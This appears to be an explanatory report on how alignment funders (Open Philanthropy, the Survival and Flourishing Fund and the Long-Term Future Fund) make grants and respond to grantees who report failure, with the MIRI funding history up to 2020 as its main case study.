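# How alignment funders have treated organizations and researchers that reported failure

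## The three funders and what counts as reporting failure

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, even when the systems are more capable than those people. Philanthropic grants fund much of the research outside universities and AI companies, and three funders have been central: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Their grantees range from institutes with dozens of staff to people working alone on a stipend.

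Many ideas in a young field fail, and grantees have occasionally said publicly that theirs did. This helps other researchers avoid repeating the same work, but it may hurt the grantee's chances of another grant by showing that the last one achieved little. It is hard to establish how funders have responded, because there are few cases and funders seldom give reasons. Funders also make decisions so differently that a smaller grant in the year after an admission of failure can mean different things from different funders.

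### How each funder decides

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of alignment research. Most of the money belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures decides which areas it will fund, and it has narrowed them over time. Staff choose the grants within those areas. According to Coefficient Giving, an investigator usually finds a potential grantee, talks to them about their work and takes the case through several stages. When a grant eligible for renewal nears its end date, staff open another investigation.

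The grants are large by the standards of the field. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, Open Philanthropy offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million, with single projects typically lasting six months to two years. It planned to spend about $40 million in five months.

Published reasons for grants are short. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, staff first consider whether a grant should have a public page. If so, the communications team drafts the text, the investigator approves it, and the grantee sometimes sees it before publication. Open Philanthropy gave a two-sentence explanation for its $11.5 million grant to No Lean Season, an anti-poverty program. It wrote that the charity evaluator GiveWell rated the program a top charity, and that Open Philanthropy followed GiveWell's advice.

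The SFF distributes mainly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. For each round it gathers a temporary panel of "recommenders" (twelve in 2024), whose judgments become grants through what the SFF calls the S-Process:

1. An organization applies, and the application doubles as a request for a Speculation Grant, an advance that a trusted individual can approve before the panel has finished. Over 95% of the applications that past rounds evaluated had received one, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A researcher without an employer must first find a fiscal sponsor, meaning a charity that will receive the money on their behalf.
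2. Each recommender draws a curve for an applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do given how many dollars the applicant already has. The curve starts at the value of the first dollar and falls to zero at the sum beyond which more money would be useless.
3. The recommenders argue with each other and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves, which determine how much of his money each of them steers.
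5. Software simulates the spending. The recommenders take turns, and each puts the next slice of money wherever their own curve is highest at that moment. Tallinn can then adjust the result.

Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to team A at 10 and the first dollar to team B at 5, and the value of each further dollar to a team falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $200,000. Ignoring the other recommenders, the first $100,000 goes entirely to A. A's next dollar is then worth 5, the same as B's first. From then on, B gets two dollars for every one that goes to A, because the value of A's dollars falls twice as fast.

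Recommenders don't vote in this system, so an applicant can do well with the support of just one. In the round covered by the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the Charter Cities Institute received a recommendation of $119,000 even though two recommenders publicly disowned the grant. An organization that admits failure could therefore put off most of a panel and still keep its grant. Recommenders also change from round to round, so an organization could lose its funding because its one supporter is not on the next panel, regardless of anything it said.

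The 2024 announcement lists about 80 recommendations, from $5,000 to $1.6 million, half of them under $145,000. It gives the sum, the receiving charity and the purpose, which is almost always general support, but not the reasons for the grant or the period it should cover. Recommenders may publish their own notes, and a few do. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the 2026 panel faced over 200 applications with a nominal 30 hours per person, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more time than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. Another 2026 recommender, in *SFF is very suboptimal*, thought the decisions were moderately good but the process was slow and bad for everyone in it. Under those conditions, some recommenders have probably never read the admissions of failure whose effect on them we would like to measure.

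The LTFF made grants with money from many donors. Its managers mostly did other work in the field and made grants part-time. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, so the average was a little over $42,000. Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)* (2026), a machine-compiled page and not a strong source, gives a median of $25,000, compared with $257,000 for Coefficient Giving. The LTFF publicly explained some of its grants at length, but applicants could opt out of this, at least under the application text reproduced in Grantable's *EA Funds*. A missing explanation may therefore reflect the grantee's wishes.

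The LTFF closed in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* attributes this to managers who preferred to do other things and to the legal trouble that unusual grants caused for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. About a quarter of the remaining money, or about $0.9 million, seeded a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, whose grants will typically stay below $150,000. The LTFF's managers kept control of the rest, about $2.8 million, and planned to spend much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that runs on the S-Process. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, names Tallinn and Moskovitz among the funders of its first round and expects that round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Individuals can apply without a sponsor. In later rounds, evaluators will also be able to read any comments about an applicant that earlier evaluators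 made widely visible. More of an applicant's record, including its failures, will therefore carry over from one panel to the next than at the SFF.

### What grantees have to report

By default, Coefficient Giving asks for no formal written reports and relies on conversations with grantees instead. Staff collect a short narrative or financial statement where the law requires one, but don't use it in renewal decisions. Open Philanthropy described informal calls about every six months on what is working, what is not and what comes next, and these were central to deciding whether to renew a grant and for how much. Staff then share the lessons internally, which is less follow-up than Open Philanthropy had once expected to do.

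The arrangement spares grantees a good deal of paperwork. It also means that grantees may give their most candid account of a failed project only to an investigator, months before any public statement or instead of one.

The main page of the 2025 call for proposals gives no guidance on negative results. It does say that interpretability methods (techniques for reading a model's internal workings) have beaten methods that ignore those workings in only a few cases. Open Philanthropy still marked applied interpretability as one of its favorite topics. Disappointing results so far evidently did not rule out funding for the topic, but this doesn't show how the staff would treat a particular team that reported its own disappointing results.

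The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) appears to publish no general duty to report on past grants and no policy on negative results. In its 2026 guidance, the SFF tells former grantees to submit a new application, because past funding doesn't guarantee more and different people will probably read it. That application is the natural place to say what became of the earlier grant, and the applicant decides how much to say. Recommenders write notes and give applicants some feedback, but the SFF publishes neither alongside the grants.

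EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that the LTFF no longer takes applications, so it has no current rules for new grantees. Its successor has come closest to a public position. In its launch announcement, the new fund promises funding that is "tolerant of failure" and expects most grants to yield little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. It also promises quarterly reports with sample explanations of grants. Its tolerance applies to the portfolio, like a venture investor's, and an investor who accepts nine failures in ten may still decline to back the same founder twice. The announcement doesn't require grantees to report their results or explain how the fund will treat someone who returns and reports that the first grant produced nothing.

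### Failure reports and their lookalikes

In this report, an admission of failure is a dated statement in which the people doing the work say that a research agenda failed, fell far short of its aim, or is being dropped for lack of promise.

A report of failure counts only if it comes from the people doing the work. When a critic or a funder declares an agenda worthless, the agenda may well lose its funding, but this isn't evidence of how funders treat candor, because the grantee hasn't reported failure. If anything, a grantee who disputes the verdict and loses funding is an opposite case, since they denied that the work had failed.

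A failure counts in this report only if it concerns the idea being tested. A negative result is evidence that the idea does not work, which makes it useful to other people in a way that an abandoned project is not. A project is inconclusive if it ends without a result because its only researcher fell ill or took another job, or because nobody had time to fix a bug in the experiment. Researchers often cannot tell whether they have a negative result or an inconclusive project, and it is even harder for a funder to tell from outside.

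The report also has to be recognizable as bad news. Organizations often change direction, and they tend to announce the new work with enthusiasm and let the old work lapse. If a team posts that it now studies language models because they have become important, its earlier agenda may or may not have failed. As a rough test, a post counts as reporting failure if someone who read nothing else would learn from it that the earlier idea had not worked. Otherwise, the funder is responding to a new plan rather than to a reported failure.

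A loose definition of reported failure would bias the answer. Counting cheerful changes of direction would make funders look generous toward failure, since such announcements give them little to object to. Counting outsiders' verdicts would make funders look harsh, since a funder who agrees with the critic will stop paying whether or not the grantee admits failure.

### An approving response: No Lean Season

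The best benchmark for a funder responding to bad news with open, documented approval comes from global poverty work. No Lean Season, a program of the nonprofit Evidence Action, gave poor farm workers in rural Bangladesh interest-free loans to travel for work in the months when food and income run short. GiveWell made it a top charity in November 2017. Trials in 2008 and 2014 had found that such support raised migration, income and consumption, but a 2013 trial had not.

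Evidence Action then tested the program at scale in a randomized trial. The program offered loans to 158,155 households in 2017, up from 16,268 the year before. According to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*, the preliminary analysis that researchers shared in September 2018 found no evidence of an effect on migration and no statistically significant effect on income or consumption. GiveWell had expected the program to produce 80% of the extra migration seen in the most successful arm of the 2014 trial. It lowered that figure to 40%, which halved its estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness. In late 2018, with Evidence Action's agreement, GiveWell removed No Lean Season from its list of top charities. It also wrote that Evidence Action's openness "has increased our confidence in Evidence Action as an organization."

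Even this trial did not settle whether the idea was wrong. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that loan officers had favored people who would have migrated anyway, which would be a fault in the execution. Other possible explanations were that severe flooding had affected the results or that the program does not work at scale.

Evidence Action was running a further trial when, in early 2019, its staff reported that the local partner had told them of improperly granted government licenses and an official's request for a bribe. Evidence Action ended the partnership, and given the 2017 result, finding a replacement would have cost too much to justify. Hollander (2019) announced the closure on GiveWell's blog on June 6 in *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*. GiveWell's praise was more measured this time. It commended the charity's transparency, but also listed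 open questions about its financial controls and choice of partners, and described its overall view of the organization as very similar to before. It continued to support Evidence Action's other work. The leftover money from GiveWell's donors went to Deworm the World, another Evidence Action program, but GiveWell planned to recommend a correspondingly smaller next grant there.

GiveWell wrote that it had come to think less of the program but more of the people behind it. Someone who saw only the list of grants to No Lean Season would find an $11.5 million grant with nothing after it, and might reasonably conclude that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had punished a charity for honesty.

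### Reading a sequence of grants

Alignment funders have rarely written anything so explicit, so the main evidence in most cases is the list of grants. The date of a grant doesn't always show whether the funder knew about a failure when it made the decision. An SFF round takes six to eight months. Applications for the main 2026 round closed on April 22, with recommendations expected in September. An organization that reported failure in August would have applied before reporting it, and its recommenders might or might not have noticed. Open Philanthropy sometimes delays a grant page at the grantee's request, so a page that appears a month after an admission may well record a decision staff made before the admission. The funder may also have learned of the failure through the six-monthly calls, long before the public did, so even a grant that predates the public statement could be a response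 to the failure.

Grants need to be compared by amount per year. If a grantee receives $2 million for two years and then $1.2 million for one, its annual funding has risen even though the total fell. Totals that organizations announce are harder to use. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) combines commitments from five named supporters without giving each one's amount or the number of years covered, and the money is for an expansion that includes a new governance division and fellowships. In SFF tables, the Speculation Grant, which is an advance, can matter more than the recommendation because the applicant keeps whichever is larger. In the 2024 list, a philosophy lab at the Australian National University was recommended for $32,000 but kept its $480,000 Speculation Grant.

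A second grant for the agenda that failed means something different from a grant to the same people for new work. GiveWell's continued support of Evidence Action is closer to the latter. When a grant is for general support, as nearly all of the SFF's recommended grants are, the grantee may spend it on either, so one has to look at what the organization was proposing to do at the time.

An organization's grants can also shrink for reasons unrelated to what it reported. The rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $5.4 million for 2020, $19.4 million for 2021, $18.1 million for 2022, $42.3 million for 2023 and $24 million for 2024. An organization whose SFF money fell by 40% between 2023 and 2024 therefore roughly kept its share of the pool. The 2023 total includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel program in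 which Tallinn was also the largest funder. SFF set its amounts after Lightspeed's and took them into account to avoid funding the same applicants twice, so a small SFF grant from that round may mean only that Lightspeed had already funded the applicant.

A renewal or a refusal does not by itself show how the funder judged candor. An honest admission of failure gives the funder reason to value the agenda less but trust the grantee more. A funder who values honesty highly may still refuse because its doubts about the agenda outweigh its trust in the grantee. Another may renew without having considered the admission, because it likes the new plan or has always liked the people. Telling these cases apart would require comparing grantees who reported failure with grantees whose work failed equally badly but who kept quiet. The second group is very hard to find, since an unreported failure looks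 from outside much like an ongoing project.

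## 2016 to early 2020: Open Philanthropy funds MIRI despite doubts about its research

In December 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reported a failure of its research. Open Philanthropy, by then its largest funder, had reviewed MIRI's work at length in 2016 and been unimpressed. By early 2020 it had nonetheless committed almost nine times as much per year to MIRI as in 2016.

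### MIRI and Agent Foundations

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI, when few others did. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. By 2016 it was spending about $2 million a year and working outside academia, mainly on a research agenda called Agent Foundations.

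An agent is a system that forms beliefs about the world and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes a search for agent designs that would behave as intended even in situations their programmers never envisioned. MIRI's researchers looked for these designs through mathematics rather than by experimenting with existing AI systems. Nate Soares, then the executive director, described the method in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). The researchers imagined having a computer the size of Jupiter, and worked on the parts of designing a safe system that they still couldn't do.

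One such obstacle was "logical uncertainty". Nobody has computed the 10^100th digit of pi, so a sensible bettor would give each digit a one in ten chance. But under the standard rules of probability, the chance that it is a 7 is either zero or one, because the definition of pi already determines the digit. Any real AI system will face questions like this, since it can't work out every consequence of what it knows. MIRI wanted rules for reasoning well about such questions.

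Another obstacle was self-reference. An AI system that designs its own successor has to judge something more capable than itself without simulating it. If it relies on proofs, it is limited by Gödel's result that no consistent and reasonably powerful formal system can prove its own consistency. MIRI also studied how a system should make decisions when other agents can predict it or are copies of it, and how it can model a world that includes it.

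Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, tried to reconstruct the argument that this research would help prevent a disaster in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). In his reconstruction, developers who lack a satisfying account of how a very capable AI system should reason will make many mistakes in designing it. People may be unable to correct the system once it is running, so even a minor mistake could be catastrophic. Soares replied that he feared mistakes that look small early on but cause serious problems later. He compared them to a choice in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes.

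### The 2016 review

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with self-reference. Open Philanthropy gave each of the four written papers to two of its four technical advisors: Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. It also commissioned reviews from eight outside academics, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The fifth result, "logical induction", was still unpublished and confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and had many conversations with its staff. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisors then met for a day to discuss their impressions.

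They concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on Agent Foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Open Philanthropy called the second conclusion particularly tentative, and some advisors thought versions of the research could be quite valuable if done well. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

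The reviews of individual papers varied more than this suggests. Three of the four written papers have public reviews, which Open Philanthropy collected in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). A paper on software that reasons about its own proofs got the best reviews. Its outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project right away. One of the advisors thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was "really unexcited about this as safety research." A paper on learning from feedback that arrives after long delays got the worst reviews. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another found errors in the proofs that were probably fixable.

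Open Philanthropy judged the reviewed work to be about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisors thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive. This was a harsh judgment, given that MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015, but it covered only five items. Open Philanthropy had also asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, to see what an additional hire might contribute, so the sample wasn't simply MIRI's best work.

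MIRI had predicted that outside reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not the work was good, arguing that they would need far more discussion than they had time for. Before the reviews, Soares put the chance that an outside reviewer would call a paper "good" at between 8% and 25%, depending on the paper. He was too pessimistic about the paper on proofs, which he gave only 10% and which did best in the reviews.

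If this is right, the negative reviews are weak evidence against MIRI. But outsiders would also have no easy way to tell whether MIRI is making progress, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews. Dewey's doubts are harder to dismiss, because he had far more time and discussion than the outside reviewers and remained unconvinced.

MIRI (2016) published a link to the reviews and described them as "generally negative". Soares found the criticisms mostly reasonable, but disagreed about the value of the papers. One paper described a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that respects the logical relations between them. Another described a method for learning from patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in pi. The simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction.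 Soares thought that neither paper was especially compelling alone, and that they were interesting because of how they related to each other, which a reviewer with only one of them could easily miss.

MIRI was thus open about a bad review without conceding that its research had failed.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its reservations about Agent Foundations. It thought one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 for one year as the amount that best signaled its attitude.

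Several of the reasons for making a grant at all had little to do with MIRI's results. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and drawing people into the field, and it wanted to compensate the staff for the time they had spent on the review. It also doubted its own judgment, since few people were qualified to assess the research and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it. If the research turned out better than it looked, few conventional funders would have supported it. MIRI had also just announced a second agenda, closer to mainstream machine learning, which Open Philanthropy thought it might like better.

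Renewal after one year was likely, but Open Philanthropy attached a warning about what would follow. It was "unlikely to continue renewing support to MIRI 2-3 years from now" without a stronger case that the research was valuable. It planned a more in-depth reassessment after two years. To renew at that point, it would probably need at least one of the following:

- a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case that Agent Foundations was relevant to safety
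- impressive results from the machine learning agenda
- new positive impact of some other kind

The last condition was broad enough that MIRI could meet it without any research results, for example by bringing more good people into the field.

### The grants grow

Dewey's 2017 assessment repeated most of the doubts. Dewey saw about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help developers build aligned AI if nobody did much other alignment research, and about a 10% chance after accounting for other research. Dewey thought the most promising alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Dewey also knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system, and noted that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about MIRI's approach.

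Dewey took seriously one objection to this last point, that social barriers could hide good work. MIRI's work on decision theory had also won few advocates among professional philosophers, yet Dewey was fairly sure it was good philosophy. But a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory had persuaded Dewey of its quality, and nobody comparable had done so for Agent Foundations as a whole.

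Dewey was still "excited to support at least some" of the research given a 10% chance. MIRI already seemed about the right size for this, and Dewey was ambivalent about funding its growth.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy nonetheless funded MIRI's growth, recommending $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. It gave two main reasons for renewing sooner than expected. First, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed logical induction very positively. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had found no one of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's research. Its advisors were still skeptical on balance, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Second, Open Philanthropy had made several other grants in the field and worried less that a large one would look like an outsized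 endorsement of MIRI.

Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the money was conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided funding more than half of a grantee's budget, so that grantees wouldn't depend on it too heavily.

In February 2019, before the last installment of the previous grant, Open Philanthropy made another of $2,112,500 over two years (MIRI 2019). It added $540,000 that November, bringing the grant to the $2,652,500 listed in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). In February 2020 it recommended a further $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) called this its largest grant to date and expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60% of its budget in 2020 and 2021, more than the usual limit of half. The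 LTFF gave MIRI $100,000 that spring.

The table counts general support by the year of payment, as MIRI did. Dividing each grant by its length would give the wrong annual totals because the grants overlap.

| Year | General support from Open Philanthropy | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.5 million | The 2016 grant |
| 2017 | $1.25 million | First installment of the 2017 grant |
| 2018 | $1.25 million | Second installment of the 2017 grant |
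| 2019 | About $2.85 million | Third installment of the 2017 grant, half of the original 2019 grant ($1.06 million) and the later $540,000 |
| 2020 and 2021 | $4.38 million a year | The other half of the original 2019 grant ($1.06 million) and the whole 2020 grant |

The grants add up to $14.6 million. The 2019 figure includes the $540,000, which presumably arrived that year, since MIRI left it out of its figures for 2020 and 2021. Without it, that figure is $2.31 million. The table excludes $150,000 that MIRI received in 2018 for a program to retrain people for AI safety work.

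About a fifth of the 2020 grant, $1.46 million, was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Delo had agreed to provide money for Open Philanthropy to allocate, initially around $5 million a year. After prosecutors charged Delo, Open Philanthropy ended the partnership. In a later update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Karnofsky (2019) wrote that Open Philanthropy never received any of Delo's money and that Moskovitz and Tuna paid the whole amount. MIRI still received the full grant, but Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) understates it as $6,243,750, the total without Delo's share.

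### A committee sets the amounts

In 2016, two program officers and the executive director weighed the case for MIRI and chose the grant amount. For the 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy left the amounts to a new body, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, made up of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the organizations concerned. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material from the grantees, met to discuss it, and then each proposed how to divide a set budget among the grantees. They could also vote to save some of the money. Each grant was the average of the members' proposals. The committee also set the amounts for several other organizations, including the research nonprofit Ought.

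Averaging makes it hard for one skeptic to end a grant. If four members would give an organization $2 million and a fifth would give it nothing, it receives $1.6 million. A single program officer with the fifth member's views might have recommended nothing. Averaging also means that one enthusiast is enough to keep a grantee from getting zero.

Open Philanthropy said it tried the committee because it found it hard to judge how much to give these grantees, and felt it wasn't giving them as much oversight and vetting as it ideally would. Another reason it gave was that other donors sometimes thought its investigations had gone deeper than they had. It ended the committee in February 2022 and handed the work to two of its own teams.

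Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy's explanations of its grants to MIRI got shorter. The 2016 grant page runs to several thousand words, and the 2017 page to a few hundred. Open Philanthropy explained the $7.7 million grant in 2020 in fewer than a hundred words, most of them about the grant's purpose and the procedure. It wrote that it saw the "basic pros and cons" much as before and that the committee's combined judgments had set the amount. Almost the same sentence appears on the 2019 page and on the page for Open Philanthropy's grants of $4.1 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The wording was standard, so it reveals little about what the committee thought of MIRI in particular.

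Open Philanthropy's pages on its MIRI grants became shorter because of a general policy change, not because of anything MIRI had done. In September 2016 Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant. Coefficient Giving's *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* attributes the change partly to the cost of producing such writeups. Open Philanthropy still intended to explain some grants in depth, but it didn't choose this one, although this grant was 15 times the size of the one that had prompted the long review.

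### Was the warning applied?

The 2019 grant came about two and a half years after the warning, when MIRI should have needed a stronger case. On a generous reading, it already had one, because Open Philanthropy had described the case as much more robust in 2017 and the warning required little more than that. But the conditions for the planned reassessment were stricter. The more serious doubt in 2016 was whether the research would make AI systems safer, and the favorable review of logical induction was weaker evidence of that than of technical quality. The explanations from 2019 and 2020 refer back to the earlier writeups and don't mention an in-depth reassessment.

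New results explain little of the increase. Logical induction was the main result behind the 2017 grant, but Dewey and Christiano had already reviewed a version of it in 2016. Since then, MIRI had written it up and an eminent outsider had admired it. After the 2017 grant, results became harder for outsiders to judge. MIRI started new lines of research in 2017, and three months before the 2019 grant, its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that MIRI would no longer share its research by default. Committee members may have seen unpublished work, but Open Philanthropy didn't report that it had impressed them.

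The new reviewer probably greatly influenced the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not generally offer a comparable grant because of such a review alone, so its existing goodwill toward MIRI must have mattered too. It named no new reviewer for the 2019 and 2020 grants.

The remaining explanation is the committee, the most visible change before the last two grants. It can't explain the whole increase, because the same procedure produced about $1.06 million a year in early 2019 and $3.85 million a year in 2020. Part of that jump replaced the 2017 grant, which had paid its last installment. MIRI was also growing, and its announcement implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year for 2020 and 2021, up from $2 million in 2016. Over the same period, Open Philanthropy's share of the budget rose from about a quarter to 60%. The larger budget and the larger share together account for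 the ninefold increase in Open Philanthropy's annual funding, although the budget could hardly have grown so much without that funding.

Most likely, one favorable review secured the 2017 renewal, and people who already thought well of MIRI then agreed to pay for its growth. The warning had no visible effect on the later grants. Open Philanthropy's doubts about the research had kept the first grant small but did not prevent much larger ones, and MIRI did not have to show publicly that its newer research was working. When MIRI reported failure in December 2020, its largest grant still had about a year left.

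## MIRI's admission of failure in December 2020 and its funding since

### The 2017 research

The research that MIRI reported as a failure was a project begun in 2017, which was newer than its Agent Foundations work and had become its largest. Developers build most advanced AI systems with gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network little by little to reduce its errors. The resulting systems are capable, but nobody designs their reasoning, so it is hard to tell what they are aiming at. MIRI hoped to find a practical way to build AI without gradient descent, so that the result would be easier to align.

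In its year-end update, MIRI (2020) said this had involved looking for new foundations for optimization, the search for whatever best achieves a goal. Researchers also wanted to learn how to build parts of a thinking system that an observer could understand as thinking, and they were experimenting with some specific alignment problems.

Little more than this is public because MIRI had stopped sharing its research by default, fearing that its findings would help others build dangerous AI sooner. It published its reasons for wanting new foundations, but not which designs the team tried or how well they worked.

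In December 2019, a year before it admitted failure, MIRI reported steady progress but said it was disappointed with the concrete results so far. Two months later, Open Philanthropy recommended its $7.7 million grant to MIRI, the largest MIRI had received at that point. The remark evidently didn't prevent the grant, but it was not an admission of failure, and the committee members who set the amount may never have read it.

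### "Largely failed"

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether it had failed because of how MIRI carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

A funder would want to know why the research failed. If MIRI had executed a good idea badly, the funder might pay another team to try it. If the theory was wrong, nobody should try it again, though the funding had at least produced a negative result. If the subject was very hard, more time might help, or it might be that nothing would. Soares knew the work as well as anyone and couldn't tell which explanation was right, so a funder had little chance of working it out from his statement.

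Soares's verdict also depended on how soon he thought someone might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. He had lost hope partly because the research was moving too slowly for that timeline. A funder who didn't expect AGI before 2100 could have accepted everything he wrote about the pace and still wanted the research to continue.

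MIRI did not shut the project down completely. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory. Some staff kept trying to rescue the research, and others turned to different experiments. Some left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them best. The leaders had no replacement for the research yet and were considering whether to host a variety of approaches, commit to a new one after a period of exploration, or carry some of the old ideas forward in another form.

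A funder could see that MIRI had changed course, roughly what it was spending, and what it had published that year. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. But MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so a funder would have learned very little from it about the project that had failed.

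The statement is therefore a clear admission of failure but a poor negative result, because other researchers couldn't learn from it which ideas to avoid. They learned only that a well-funded team had spent three years looking for an alternative to gradient descent and had lost hope. Funders learned something about Soares's honesty, since he had volunteered bad news that nobody outside MIRI could have discovered. But unless MIRI explained more in private, they couldn't tell whether it had made a good attempt at a hard problem or a bad attempt at an easier one. Open Philanthropy may have heard such an explanation, given its habit of informal calls with grantees.

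### MIRI's money at the time

MIRI reported receiving $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, $903,000 from the SFF and about $1.1 million from others. These amounts add up to about $6.4 million, and MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million. The $1.1 million presumably includes $100,000 from the LTFF and $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity from which MIRI had expected twice as much.

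Open Philanthropy had committed its money for 2020, and the same amount for 2021, by February 2020, so none of it was a response to the admission. It apparently kept this commitment, since MIRI still described the 2020 grant as about $7.7 million in May 2021. But canceling a grant halfway through would have been a drastic step, so keeping it is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy took the news.

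MIRI wrote in a summary for the forum LessWrong, "Our funding situation is good." It held no fundraiser that winter and planned to make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. Because MIRI was not asking the public for money when it admitted failure, and still had a year of its largest grant to come, it risked much less than a grantee whose only grant is about to run out.

The SFF's money is harder to interpret, because MIRI announced a new SFF award of $563,000 in the same post as the failure, and a reader could easily think the grant was a reward. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) covers the round that produced the grant. Six recommenders took part, two of whom, Oliver Habryka and Eric Rogstad, agreed to be named. The SFF announcement does not include the reasons for the grant or the date of the decision.

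The recommenders must have decided before MIRI published the post, so they were not responding to the public admission. They may still have known about the failure, since MIRI could have told them in its application or in conversation, and anyone who had followed MIRI closely would have seen its disappointment in 2019. MIRI wrote that the award would support its research "going forward", which is consistent with the recommenders knowing that the old project was ending. It is equally consistent with ordinary general support, which is how the SFF described the grant.

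If the recommenders did know, they took the news calmly. Any of them could have vetoed the panel's endorsement of the grant, and none did. MIRI also received about 15% of the $3.6 million in the round, more than any other applicant except the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. If the recommenders didn't know, the award is not evidence of how funders treat failure.

The table lists what the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended for MIRI itself. It leaves out AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program, which applied separately and received some of their money through MIRI.

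| Round | Amount | Details |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2020 | $340,000 | $280,000 from Tallinn, $40,000 from the donor Jed McCaleb and $20,000 from the SFF's own fund |
| Second half of 2020 | $543,000 | All from Tallinn; MIRI reported $20,000 more |
| 2021 to 2023 | None | |
| 2024 | $54,000 | All from Tallinn |
| 2025 | $1,607,000 | A matching pledge, payable only if MIRI raised money elsewhere |
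| 2026 | None | |

This table alone doesn't show that the SFF dropped MIRI once it admitted failure. The SFF doesn't list unsuccessful applicants, so MIRI may not have applied in the years without a grant. MIRI also had plenty of money by then, so even a recommender who admired it might have given it little or nothing.

### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

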